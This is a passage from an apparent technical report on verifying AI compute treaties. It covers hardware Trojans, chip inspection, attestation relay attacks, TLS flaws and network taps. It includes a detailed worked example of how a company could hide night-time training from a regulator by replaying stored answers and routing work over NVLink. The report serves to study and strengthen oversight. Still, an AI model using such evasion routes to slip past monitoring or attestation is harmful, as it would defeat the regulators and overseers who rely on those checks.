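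- **Fabrication.** The factory receives the finished layout and could change it. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a working chip with a Trojan called A2. It collects a little electric charge each time a nearby wire switches. An unusual series of instructions makes the wire switch fast enough to fill the Trojan's tiny store of charge, which then gives the attacker's program full control of the processor.
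- **Packaging.** Somebody could put a different piece of silicon into the package. This is a recognised threat, but there seems to be no public case of a state doing it to a security chip.
- **Key provisioning.** Flashbots describes how manufacturers collect the public keys of finished chips in a database for the attestation service. Anyone who can add an entry can make a false device look genuine. In 2015 The Intercept published documents describing how British and American agencies stole SIM-card keys from the manufacturer Gemalto. Gemalto agreed that the agencies had probably broken into its network but denied that they had taken keys on a massive scale.
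- **Shipping.** A report by TAME, a forum on trusted microelectronics, warns of attackers who compromise routers and other devices in transit. Documents from the US National Security Agency, published in 2014, describe its staff intercepting network equipment, installing implants and sending it on to the customer.

A country does not avoid these risks by making the chips at home. Semiconductor Engineering's fabrication expert points out that a domestic factory can also employ spies.

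### A Trojan without any extra circuits

A2 adds parts to the chip, so a sufficiently good picture might reveal it. Some other Trojans change only the dopants, the small amounts of other elements that a factory adds to silicon to make transistors. Changing the type of dopant in part of a logic gate can fix the gate's output at 0 or 1 while leaving every wire and transistor in place.

*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (Paar, 2022) discusses a Trojan of this kind, which Paar and colleagues described in 2013. Their example was the random-number generator in some Intel processors, which should produce numbers with 128 unpredictable bits. Dopant changes could fix most of the bits inside the generator and leave only 32 unpredictable. Because the generator encrypts its output, the numbers would still look random and pass the standard tests. The researchers worked from Intel's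 published description of the generator and did not alter an Intel chip.

A serving program could then create a signing key that others can guess, as with the altered AMD microcode that always returned 4. With 32 unpredictable bits, there are only about 4.3 billion possible keys. An attacker who could test 100,000 of them a second against the public key would find the right one within 12 hours. The processor would still report the correct hashes, and the attacker would never have to touch the server.

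Ordinary testing is poor at finding Trojans because it checks whether a chip does what it should, not whether it also does something else. If a Trojan activates only when the chip receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

### Proof and suspicion

Nobody has publicly proved that a state hid a Trojan in the silicon of a commercial chip during manufacture, and the most famous stories remain allegations. *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*, from the European computing network HiPEAC, mentions that Syrian radar failed during an Israeli air strike in 2007, "purportedly" because of a hardware Trojan. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added spy chips to Supermicro server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the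 chips.

The proved cases of tampering are Crypto AG's machines and the equipment that the NSA intercepted in transit. The Michigan team showed that the A2 Trojan works in a manufactured chip, which is evidence that a factory could insert one, but not that any factory has. The lack of a proved case is only weak reassurance, since a successful silicon Trojan would be very hard to find. But states also have cheaper options that are easier to deny afterwards, such as stealing a key or using a firmware flaw.

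A buyer can refuse a chip without proof that it contains a back door. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to include location tracking, and said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was already mature. It asked the company to support its explanation with documents.

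NVIDIA replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anybody access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should never have secret back doors or kill switches, because attackers would eventually find and use them.

Neither the regulator nor NVIDIA published technical evidence on whether the H20 had a back door, and NVIDIA had no way to prove that it didn't. An attestation report from the chip would not have settled the question, because its certificates also lead back to NVIDIA. The United States would probably react the same way to a treaty that relied on reports from Huawei's accelerators.

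The dispute also suggests that buyers may distrust governance hardware. Some verifiers would like a chip to report its location or stop working when a licence expires. A buyer could reasonably call either function a back door unless the buyer knew exactly what the function did and had a say in who could use it.

### Hardware that both sides can inspect

One response is to publish the design. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners launched in 2019, does this for a complete security chip, including its circuits and firmware. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is an open root of trust that a company can build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. It measures the first firmware to load and derives its signing keys with the DICE method that BlueField cards also use.

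With an open design, a rival state's engineers can examine how the root of trust protects its secrets, and they might catch a mistake like the one that left the secret fuses in AMD's EPYC Milan writable. They can also compute the reference values themselves. But they cannot tell from the design files whether the factory built that design. Caliptra is an open block inside an otherwise proprietary chip, so they would also have to worry about the rest of the chip.

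The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a more ambitious proposal. In *Part II* of a three-part series on the idea, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two main components, a "guarantee processor" that monitors an accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. Ansari reports a recommendation to base the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra.

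In the most robust version, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the accelerator, perhaps in place of the network card. It can then check the data itself instead of relying on the accelerator's reports, so the accelerator could come from a vendor the verifier distrusts. If the company with ten thousand accelerators installed such devices, the regulator would need to trust the guarantee processors and their enclosures, which are much simpler than the accelerators.

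The proposal also deals with the concern behind the H20 dispute. The rules can change only if enough of the parties named in advance approve, so neither the vendor nor a single government could add a new form of surveillance alone. Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering is enough for checking past work, but guaranteeing future behaviour would require one that permanently disables the accelerator when somebody tries to break in.

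Designers can build the guarantee processor into the accelerator or add it afterwards. A built-in processor is harder to disconnect, and if it is on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator, an attacker cannot divert accelerators before it is installed. But deep integration makes outside inspection harder and requires the accelerator manufacturer's help. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in devices would replace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If one started in January 2027, that would be between late 2030 and late 2034.

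An added device could arrive sooner and would be easier to take to a laboratory, but the owner might find a way to bypass it. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027. That date looks very optimistic, because in April 2026 Ansari still classed the underlying technology as needing research and development. Ansari also warns that relying on one guarantee processor creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of an accelerator's data passes through one.

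FPGAs, which Cankaya and colleagues favour, narrow the problem by hiding the final circuit from the factory. An attacker at the factory can still target the circuits that every customer uses, such as those that load the configuration or convert light into bits. Attackers can also alter the configuration itself. Paar's talk also covers FPGA Trojans, and researchers from the same group have altered the configuration of a security-certified USB drive to weaken its encryption. That attack required access to the drive on its way to the customer, but not to a chip factory.

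| Approach | What the verifier no longer has to take on trust | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan | The design of the security chip | The factory, and everyone who handles the chip before delivery |
| Caliptra | The design of the root of trust | The factory and the proprietary circuits around the open block |
| flexHEG on the data path | The accelerator's own account of its work | The guarantee processor, its enclosure and the connection to the accelerator |
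| FPGA configured after manufacture | That nobody in the factory targeted this particular circuit | The FPGA's fixed circuits, the design software and the stored configuration |

All four approaches depend on somebody confirming that the finished chip matches its published design.

### Comparing finished chips with their designs

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether imaging a chip can reveal differences from its design file. It used four chips, each from a different generation. Generations are named in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean smaller features. One team created ten differences between each chip and its design file. The other removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to look for logic cells that did not match the file. A cell is a small standard circuit,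 such as a gate that combines two bits.

| Chip | Cells | Differences found | False alarms | Time to photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | About 36 hours |

Finding 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells is impressive. All three missed changes were replaced cells, which are harder to spot than added ones. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, said in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that machine learning could probably find the missed changes.

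In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used better software on the same photographs and found every change in all four chips, without machine learning. The software averaged many pictures of each type of cell and compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright spots. It also raised fewer false alarms on every chip except the 65 nm one.

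But they also found a more basic problem, which was that in every generation some cells with different functions looked the same or nearly the same. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when they match. Another pair was a cell that always supplies a 0 and one that always supplies a 1. If a chip used a permanent 0 to keep a debugging function off, swapping that cell for one that supplies a 1 could switch the function on.

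Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to design a back door in Ibex, an open-source processor core, that gives a program privileges it should not have. The inspection method could not detect the back door. OpenTitan uses the same core, so publishing a design does not by itself protect it from this attack.

As a defence, designers can use the software that identifies the lookalike cells to decide which ones to avoid. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the chip's size or speed. More sensitive microscopy can distinguish some of the pairs and reveal changes in dopants, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. They considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another, and they see no practical defence against a factory with unlimited freedom to change the chip.

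Designers can also try to leave no room in a chip's layout for an attacker to insert a Trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect layouts for a 7 nm process against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

AI accelerators are much harder to inspect because they are so large. The inspected area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while an H100 measures about 814. At the same speed, one microscope would need around 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph just the lowest layer of a single H100, and the H100's smaller features would probably need more detailed pictures. A small security chip with one square millimetre of logic would take about a day and a half. This is a strong argument for putting the evidence in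 a small separate device instead of establishing trust in the whole accelerator.

Inspection also destroys the chip, so a laboratory has to judge the chips used in the servers by examining a sample of others. Suppose the company wants to hide work on a tenth of its 1,250 servers and fits each of those with an altered security chip. If inspectors choose chips at random and can recognise every altered one, opening 29 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they had only a 70% chance of recognising each altered chip they opened, they would need to open 42.

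Opening more chips does not help if the microscope cannot detect the change, because every altered chip will pass whether the inspectors open 29 or 290. A factory that altered its master pattern would change every chip in the same way, so detecting the change would depend on how well the inspectors examine the chips, not how many they open.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors review chip designs and then check a few randomly chosen finished chips against them. They also want inspectors and cameras in the factories, which they consider highly feasible within a year. This monitoring would make it harder to divert chips or omit the agreed security features, but it would be less useful against a dopant change that looks like ordinary production. Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop an automatic way to match a scanned chip to its published design.

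Public research may not solve this problem quickly. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware and found that academic work was falling further behind current chip generations. Only 30 of the papers' tools and data sets had been published, and the reviewers could reproduce the key results of seven. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and in practice reverse engineering is mostly used for national security and supply-chain assurance. A powerful state may therefore have better methods than the published ones, but it might not want to share them with the rival whose chips it is inspecting. An inspectorate acting for several states would need methods that all of them could repeat.

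*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences from design to fabrication and concludes that none is enough alone. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the most important chips, and having neutral organisations carry them out. For AI verification, this would mean concentrating on the security chips that produce the evidence. This looks like a sensible way to reduce the risk, but rival states would still have to agree on how much remaining risk to accept.

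### Three decades of attempts in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for much longer. An inspector can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the design. Since the early 1990s, researchers have worked on "information barriers", machines that show only a pass or fail result, like the CIVET system mentioned earlier.

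The owner of a warhead and the inspector both have to trust the machine that measures it. The owner needs to know that the machine will not leak the measurement, and the inspector needs to know that it has no hidden switch that makes a fake warhead pass. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that after almost thirty years of work no system had satisfied both. The inspector may want to take the machine away afterwards to examine it, but the owner cannot allow that because the machine has handled secret data. A guarantee processor that has handled a company's model weights would cause the same dispute.

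Simplicity was a goal from the start, but most of the prototypes were rather complex. One used Windows XP to collect its data. An earlier machine by Kütt and Glaser's own team ran Linux on a board with an FPGA and a modern processor, and parts of the design were proprietary. In practice, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed inspectors only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear.

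Kütt and Glaser then tried going back in time. They built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 6502 processor, which dates from the 1970s. They had two main reasons:

- The processor has only 4,237 transistors and runs at one megahertz, which leaves very little room for hidden functions. Enthusiasts have photographed it and reconstructed its complete circuit.
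- Nobody designing a processor in the 1970s could have planned a back door for a warhead inspection system that did not yet exist.

The machine records 262,144 gamma-ray detections, sorts them into twelve energy ranges and compares the totals with those from a warhead known to be genuine. This takes two to three minutes. The prototype could detect subtle differences between small radioactive sources in the laboratory, but the team did not test it on warheads.

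An old processor removes many, but not all, of the worries about a modern factory. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm that they had an old one. The prototype also has a commercial high-voltage supply and a commercial chip that converts the detector's signal into numbers. A Trojan in that chip could falsify the measurement before the trusted processor received it.

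The idea does not transfer easily to AI. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 19 million times as many as a 6502. Even the much simpler task of hashing the text that a 256-GPU unit sends to customers would be far beyond a 6502. The text comes out at 96 megabytes a second, so the processor would have to handle 96 bytes in every clock cycle, and it works on one byte at a time. A vintage processor could perhaps do a small final step, such as comparing two hashes and lighting a lamp if they match.

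Other arms control researchers have tried to keep electronics out of the sensitive step. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a proposal that physically scrambles the measurement, much as a hash would, before any detector records it. Passive optical splitters avoid electronics for the same reason.

### Several chips instead of one

If two states cannot agree on a chip, each can bring its own. Both chips do the same calculation on the same data, and the two sides compare the results. One uncompromised chip is enough to expose a false result from the other. The Secure Gateway Device and the audit room with three sets of computers both work this way.

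The benefit of using several chips depends on whether they can fail separately. If an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each of three chips, and those chances are independent, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all three and making them report the same false result. If there is also a 2% chance that all three share an exploitable flaw, the overall chance rises to about 2.1%, and adding a fourth chip with the same flaw would barely reduce it.

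Systems developed separately can still share flaws. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than expected by chance, partly because different programmers had made similar mistakes on the difficult parts.

Chips from rival states could also share flaws for more practical reasons. They might contain the same licensed circuit block, come from the same factory or rely on the same design software. Two security chips based on OpenTitan would share its published design, so a mistake there could affect both. The sides would need to trace the origin of each component and preferably use different designs, factories and software. This is much easier for a device that only computes hashes than for a modern accelerator, which few companies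 can make.

Comparison also gives a state a way to stall an inspection. A dishonest chip can cause a disagreement at any time, so the state could keep creating disputes for the two sides to investigate.

The method works only if both chips have access to the data. If a single accelerator reports which model it has loaded, no other chip has the information to check that report. Two guarantee processors, one from each state, might solve this by monitoring the same accelerator's inputs and outputs. The prover would then have a foreign chip next to its model weights and would need to strictly control everything that chip could send out.

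## Whether attestations add up to an account of the whole cluster

Suppose every key is safe, the firmware has no flaws and both sides trust the chipmaker. The company with ten thousand accelerators gives the regulator a full set of passing attestation reports. The regulator still cannot conclude that nothing undeclared ran on the cluster. A report may have come from a different machine, some devices may never have reported, and a correct report may reveal little about the work the device did.

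### Evidence from the wrong machine

In a relay attack, one machine presents another machine's evidence as its own. For example, server B, an ordinary machine whose memory the company can read, could present evidence from server A, which runs the approved software in a TEE.

1. The regulator tries to connect to A, but the company's network directs the connection to B.
2. The regulator sends a nonce, and B forwards it to A.
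3. A signs the nonce together with its measurements and returns the evidence to B.
4. B forwards the evidence to the regulator.
5. The certificates, nonce and measurements are all correct, so the regulator starts sending data to B.

The nonce rules out an old recording, but it does not show which machine is at the other end of the connection. If B forwards the regulator's requests to A and returns A's answers, the service works as expected.

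The damage from relay depends on what the regulator sends. If it sends the secret questions of a safety test, the company can read them and train a later model to pass. The workload certificates described earlier would be less vulnerable, because B cannot sign an answer with A's key. Relay also does little to hide B from a regulator that expects a report from every listed processor, since A can sign only with its own chip number.

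### The flaw in attested TLS

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, starts each connection with a handshake. The two sides agree on fresh encryption keys, and the server proves its identity with a private key. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to the connection. To prevent relay, the evidence must include something that ties it to that specific connection.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tests seven ways to perform attestation during the handshake. Some use a random number from the client, some the server's public key, and others a combination of several values. ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, found a relay attack on all seven.

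Sardar (2026) explains in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* that the attacks on designs that include the server's public key require the server's private key to have leaked. The public record of the flaw, CVE-2026-33697, lists the same condition. According to *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, the evidence identifies the key but not the connection, so anyone with the private key can relay the evidence.

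An outside attacker would first need another flaw to obtain the private key, which should never leave the TEE. A prover has more options, because the attacks on memory buses and on AMD's Secure Processor can expose keys inside protected virtual machines. A key might also be guessable, because some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poorly randomised numbers while reporting success. Nobody has shown that this weakened a particular attested TLS product.

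Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing because the flaw's severity score is 7.5, higher than Fabricked's 5.9. The comparison is not very informative because it leaves out TEE.fail, which can supply the kind of key a relay attack needs. TEE.fail has no score, since the chipmakers consider physical attacks out of scope.

The flaw affected several products:

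| System | Status by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI | Versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 vulnerable on both AMD and Intel processors |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Versions before 1.16.0 vulnerable to relay |
| Meta's Private Processing, for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable in early September, according to the researchers |
| Privasys's connection software | Moved to attestation after the handshake on 4 September |
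| Sample code from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Withdrawn from maintenance on 22 July |

The Contrast entry comes from OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026). The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the problem, but its review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

Cocos AI also had a simpler flaw with a higher score of 9.1. On AMD processors, its client could accept evidence with an empty REPORT_DATA field, which should contain the link to the connection.

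SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes the problem as a diversion attack, in which the network redirects a client to a compromised machine. The researchers treat diversion and relay as separate attacks, and found that relay still worked after they fixed diversion in their model. Diversion is possible because the evidence identifies the software but not the server the client meant to reach. A regulator that wants a report from a particular server should therefore check the chip number as well as the software's hash.

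### Attestation after the handshake

One repair is to sign the evidence after the handshake, when both ends can compute a value from the connection's secret keys. The server includes this value in the evidence. Usama and Tiru (2026) describe this method in a presentation to the IETF. In the two-server example, B has one connection to the regulator and another to A. The connections have different secrets, so the value in A's evidence doesn't match the one the regulator computes, and the regulator rejects the evidence.

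In *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026) want to keep attestation inside the handshake. Their evidence includes a value computed from the handshake's opening messages and the server's public key. Both sides put fresh random data in those messages, so each connection produces a different value. Sheffer and colleagues argue that this resists relay just as well. Sardar and colleagues disagree because anyone watching the network can read the opening messages. They think the value must depend on a secret that only the two ends share.

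Part of this dispute is about what runs inside the TEE. If the TLS software runs outside it, a hostile host could ask the TEE to sign evidence for a connection that the host controls. Sheffer and colleagues require the TEE to check the request against the key it holds, and assume the key was created inside the TEE and never left. They say their design still needs formal validation. Sardar co-wrote the competing proposal, so neither side is neutral. If the prover may have extracted the key, attestation after the handshake looks safer for the verifier.

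The dispute has left the IETF without an agreed protocol. In July 2026, *Intra-handshake.fail* (Sardar, 2026) named three drafts as vulnerable, and one was withdrawn by its authors four days later. The document list in the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that by late September the working group had adopted only a description of goals and use cases. Both competing protocols were still individual proposals.

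If attestation happens after the handshake, an application could use the connection before the attestation check has finished. The regulator's software, for example, might send its secret questions too early. In the meeting notes in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asks how to prevent this.

TLSLatch closes the gap by holding back the client's data until the check succeeds. It is designed to work without changes to applications or their TLS software (Gu, Chen and colleagues, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, 2026). It attests the server's key share, a fresh public number from which the two ends compute the connection's keys. B could copy A's key share but would not have the matching secret, so it could not decrypt the traffic. In tests on a protected virtual machine from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon, small requests took 57% to 65% less time than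 with a design that puts one encrypted connection inside another.

TLSLatch does not stop a relay attack by someone who has the service's certificate key and can read data inside a TEE that the client accepts. In verification, the prover already has the key and plenty of suitable TEEs, so it would need only a way to read data inside one of them.

PRA-TLS addresses a different weakness from the CVE. Intel's SGX protects only part of a program, called an enclave. Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRA-TLS* that a malicious application can tamper with a genuine enclave's inputs or call its functions in the wrong order, and the enclave's attestation will still pass. PRA-TLS therefore attests the calling application too. It uses two enclaves that can compute the same secret key only if they are on the same machine and have the same signer, so evidence about an application on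 another machine fails. But the design depends on the Linux kernel remaining unmodified after start-up. A prover normally controls the kernel, so a regulator would need some other assurance that the kernel was safe.

Sakurai suggests that TEE Anchor's ownership certificates also protect against relay attacks, because they show that the machine belongs to an organisation that keeps attackers away from it. As with physical attacks, this does not help when that organisation is the prover.

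### A borrowed GPU report

An attacker can also relay the attestation of a single component. After extracting an Intel attestation key from the memory bus, Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They combined a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer. Two applications built on dstack, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, accepted the combination while running without any TEE protection.

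The GPU's signature was valid, and nobody had broken NVIDIA's keys. The verifier normally relies on approved software in the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU is in the same server. Because the processor report was forged, no approved software made this check, and the GPU's report did not identify the server it was in.

A list that pairs each processor with its GPUs would make this trick much harder. During an inspection, the regulator could record the identity keys of the eight GPUs in each server and later reject a report from any other GPU. The company could still take a listed GPU to another machine, so the regulator would also need seals or repeat inspections.

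### Devices that never report

Attestation can identify only the devices that report, so the regulator needs an independent list of the devices that ought to report. Chuang and colleagues recommend a list of approved processors in secure locations, and several blockchain networks are building one. In the IETF discussions that Sardar and colleagues summarise, participants asked where a verifier would get the genuine chip numbers.

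Keylime, an open-source attestation system, has an enrolment component called the registrar. Sasaki and colleagues explain that it collects each machine's TPM keys and certificate and confirms that the signing key belongs to that TPM. This prevents an impostor from taking a listed machine's place. But if the company never enrols a server, the registrar has no record that it exists.

The list therefore has to come from somewhere else. Inspectors could count the machines and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturers' sales records. For the company's 1,250 servers, the list would cover the processors, 10,000 accelerators, DPUs and every other network card. The regulator would also need to approve repairs, because parts in a large cluster regularly fail and need replacing. If the company could add replacements to the list without approval, it could report a working accelerator as broken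 and use it elsewhere.

Network cards are especially easy to add or move. An unlisted card in a spare slot could carry undeclared traffic while the listed DPU signs accurate records of everything else. The company could also put the listed DPU in a cheap server that handles a little ordinary traffic. BlueField-3's measurements identify the card but not the server it is installed in.

Moving a card requires cutting its power, which leaves a gap in the signed traffic log. The regulator could treat any unexplained gap as a reason to inspect the server. Traffic counts from the switches could also reveal an unlisted card, if they included traffic that no listed card had recorded. But the regulator would need to trust those counts and have an accurate map of the cables.

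### Traffic that bypasses the network cards

Even a complete list of network cards leaves out an important part of the cluster. GPUs in the same server, or the same rack in newer systems, exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network cards. Engineers call a group of GPUs connected this way a scale-up domain because they work together almost like one large machine.

How much training could go unseen depends on the size of the group. Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. Eight would perform 8.3 × 10²¹ operations in a 30-day month, about 1/1,200 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A rack of 72 would perform nine times as many at the same speed, and newer GPUs are faster. A single server could fine-tune an existing model without its network card recording much, but it could not train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time.

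A larger run would have to exchange data between groups over the back-end network. The company could reduce this traffic by training separately on each group for a while and then combining the results. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, each group would send 140 gigabytes in one full exchange, the same amount transferred when loading the model onto a server for ordinary use.

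Attestation of the NVLink switch chip covers its firmware but not the traffic passing through it. The GPU performance counters that might help account for that traffic are off in the fully protected mode.

### What a traffic record means

As the 140-gigabyte example shows, a byte count does not identify the model, and neither does a hash of encrypted packets. A card's evidence also describes only the card. The DPU can run the approved software while the GPUs next to it train a forbidden model.

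Workload certificates provide much better evidence of which model produced an answer, but not of the answer's purpose. If the company used its approved model to write millions of answers and then trained a forbidden model on them, every certificate would be valid, and the traffic would look like that of a busy customer. The regulator would need account records or evidence from staff to find out who received the answers and what they did with them.

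### One unit for one month

One of the company's units has 256 GPUs in 32 servers. Each server has an attested DPU that keeps the signed log of traffic on the front-end network. Separate cards without such a log carry the back-end traffic. The company declares that the unit spent the month serving one model to customers at a constant 385,000 tokens a second.

At 250 bytes per token, each server should send about 3 megabytes a second, and the unit should send about 250 terabytes in 30 days. Each of the 32 DPUs signs a record every second, for a total of 82.9 million. All the signatures are valid, no records are missing and the byte counts match the declaration. The regulator picks 3,200 records at random, obtains the text and repeats the computations. The declared model produces the same answers every time.

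The company could still have cheated by using eight of the servers for six hours each night to train an undeclared model over NVLink and the back-end network. To keep those servers' DPUs busy, it could have had them replay prompts and answers from earlier in the month, sending them to accounts it controls. Replaying stored text takes almost no GPU time.

These repeats make up 6.25% of the records, but they pass the regulator's test because the declared model did once produce the answers. The regulator might notice if its sample contained both an original and its copy, but the chance of that is under 1%. Comparing the hashes of all the records would catch exact copies, so the company would divide the text differently between records.

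The hidden run would use 11,520 GPU-hours and perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations. If all 39 units in the cluster did the same and combined their work, the company would reach the EU's threshold in about 15 months.

Assuming that the keys, firmware and vendor are sound, the regulator has established that:

- The 32 listed cards started the agreed software and signed unbroken records for the month.
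- Those cards sent out about 250 terabytes.
- The declared model can produce the answers in the 3,200 sampled records. If at least 0.1% of all the records had contained text that it could not produce, the sample would have exposed this with 96% probability.

The company's other claims are consistent with the evidence, but the evidence does not establish them.

| Claim | What the evidence leaves open | Record that would help close the gap |
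|---|---|---|
| The DPUs were in the declared servers | The company may have moved a card before the month began | Inspection records, intact seals and matching counts from switches |
| The servers had no other outside connection | An unlisted card sends no report | A physical inventory and a map of all the cables |
| The servers computed the answers when they sent them | They may have repeated stored text | Serial numbers signed by the serving program in a TEE |
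| The GPUs did no undeclared training | NVLink and back-end traffic did not pass through the DPUs | Logs from the back-end cards, workload certificates and records of GPU activity |
| The answers were for customers | The company may have used them as training data | Account records, staff interviews and whistleblower reports |

The regulator could also run a surprise load test by sending enough new prompts to occupy all 256 GPUs. If a quarter of them were busy training, the unit could produce only about 289,000 tokens a second. But the company could pause its hidden run during the test, so a short test would not rule out training during the rest of the night. Wiping the GPUs' memory during the test would make the run harder to hide.

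Power meters would provide a record that does not depend on the network. Baker and colleagues propose using them to estimate the total computation in a data centre and checking whether the declared work adds up to that total. In this example, a simple check would pass because the eight servers were busy, as the company declared. The regulator would also have to recognise the repeated answers and exclude them from the total. Baker and colleagues discuss how to account for duplicated operations, but they list accurately predicting a workload's efficiency and power use as an open problem. A 10% error in the prediction for this unit could hide the entire night-time run.

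## What physical observation cannot see and what it still has to trust

The main advantage of network taps over attestation is that they do not depend on a signing key inside the prover's accelerators. But a tap records only what crosses its cable, and a prover can do a great deal of computing without using it. Taps at the cluster's boundary would therefore have missed the example company's night-time training run, just as the company's network cards did.

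### Work that stays inside a rack or pod

The GPUs in an NVL72 rack exchange data over copper links, and a passive splitter cannot copy that data. But one such rack is too slow to train a frontier model from scratch in a reasonable time.

Cankaya warns that a larger rack NVIDIA is planning, the NVL576, could train a frontier model by early 2026 standards while keeping all traffic between its GPUs inside the rack. This looks a little too pessimistic. As NVIDIA described it in 2025, the rack would have a peak training speed of 5 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. It would take about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, which the largest training runs had already passed, according to outside estimates.

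Google's TPU pods are a bigger blind spot, because a whole frontier run could finish inside one pod without crossing a tap placed between pods. Google lists a peak speed of 4.25 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for its Ironwood pod, which links 9,216 of the company's own accelerators. At 40% of that speed, the pod would perform 10²⁶ operations in 68 days. Many of its internal links are optical, but each fibre carries light in both directions. The parts that separate the two directions, together with the pod's optical switches, use up most of the light that a splitter would need to tap these links.

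Cankaya describes two ways to tap copper links. The maker of the switch chip could add a port that copies a sample of the traffic, or engineers could insert a retimer, a chip that regenerates the electrical signal partway along the link. Current retimers each delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds, and their makers would also have to add a port for the copy. Either option would take at least a year to reach manufacturing. If rival states used the modified switch, the verifier would have to trust NVIDIA to copy the traffic honestly.

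If nobody taps the copper, the verifier has to rely on the storage network and the boundary. Storage taps show which models the servers load and save, but not extra work by a declared model already in memory.

### Traffic that only a TEE can decrypt

A tap can copy encrypted traffic, but Baker and colleagues point out that the copy is useful for verification only if somebody shares the key. The prover's servers usually hold the keys for each session, so the prover can store them and give them to the audit facility after the session ends. A TEE prevents this by creating the keys inside the chip and hiding them from the operator. If the TEE then deletes them, not even the manufacturer can recover them.

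NVIDIA's progress on trusted execution therefore makes its machines harder to check with taps. According to Cankaya, however, most frontier computing still used unencrypted internal networks in April 2026, and Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's Instinct accelerators do not encrypt the links between accelerators.

A treaty could require the prover to leave tapped links unencrypted, but cloud customers would then lose their protection against the operator. The two sides could also agree on a program inside the TEE that releases keys for audits. The verifier would then need to trust the TEE's vendor, which the taps were supposed to avoid.

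### Missing cables and missing data centres

Taps can account for all of a cluster's traffic only if every route out of the cluster passes through one. Servers usually have a separate network port for remote management, so the verifier has to tap that network too. It also has to make sure that nobody adds a cable, hides a radio transmitter or carries out a disk. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and holds as much data as a leak of 100 bits a second would carry in about 2,500 years.

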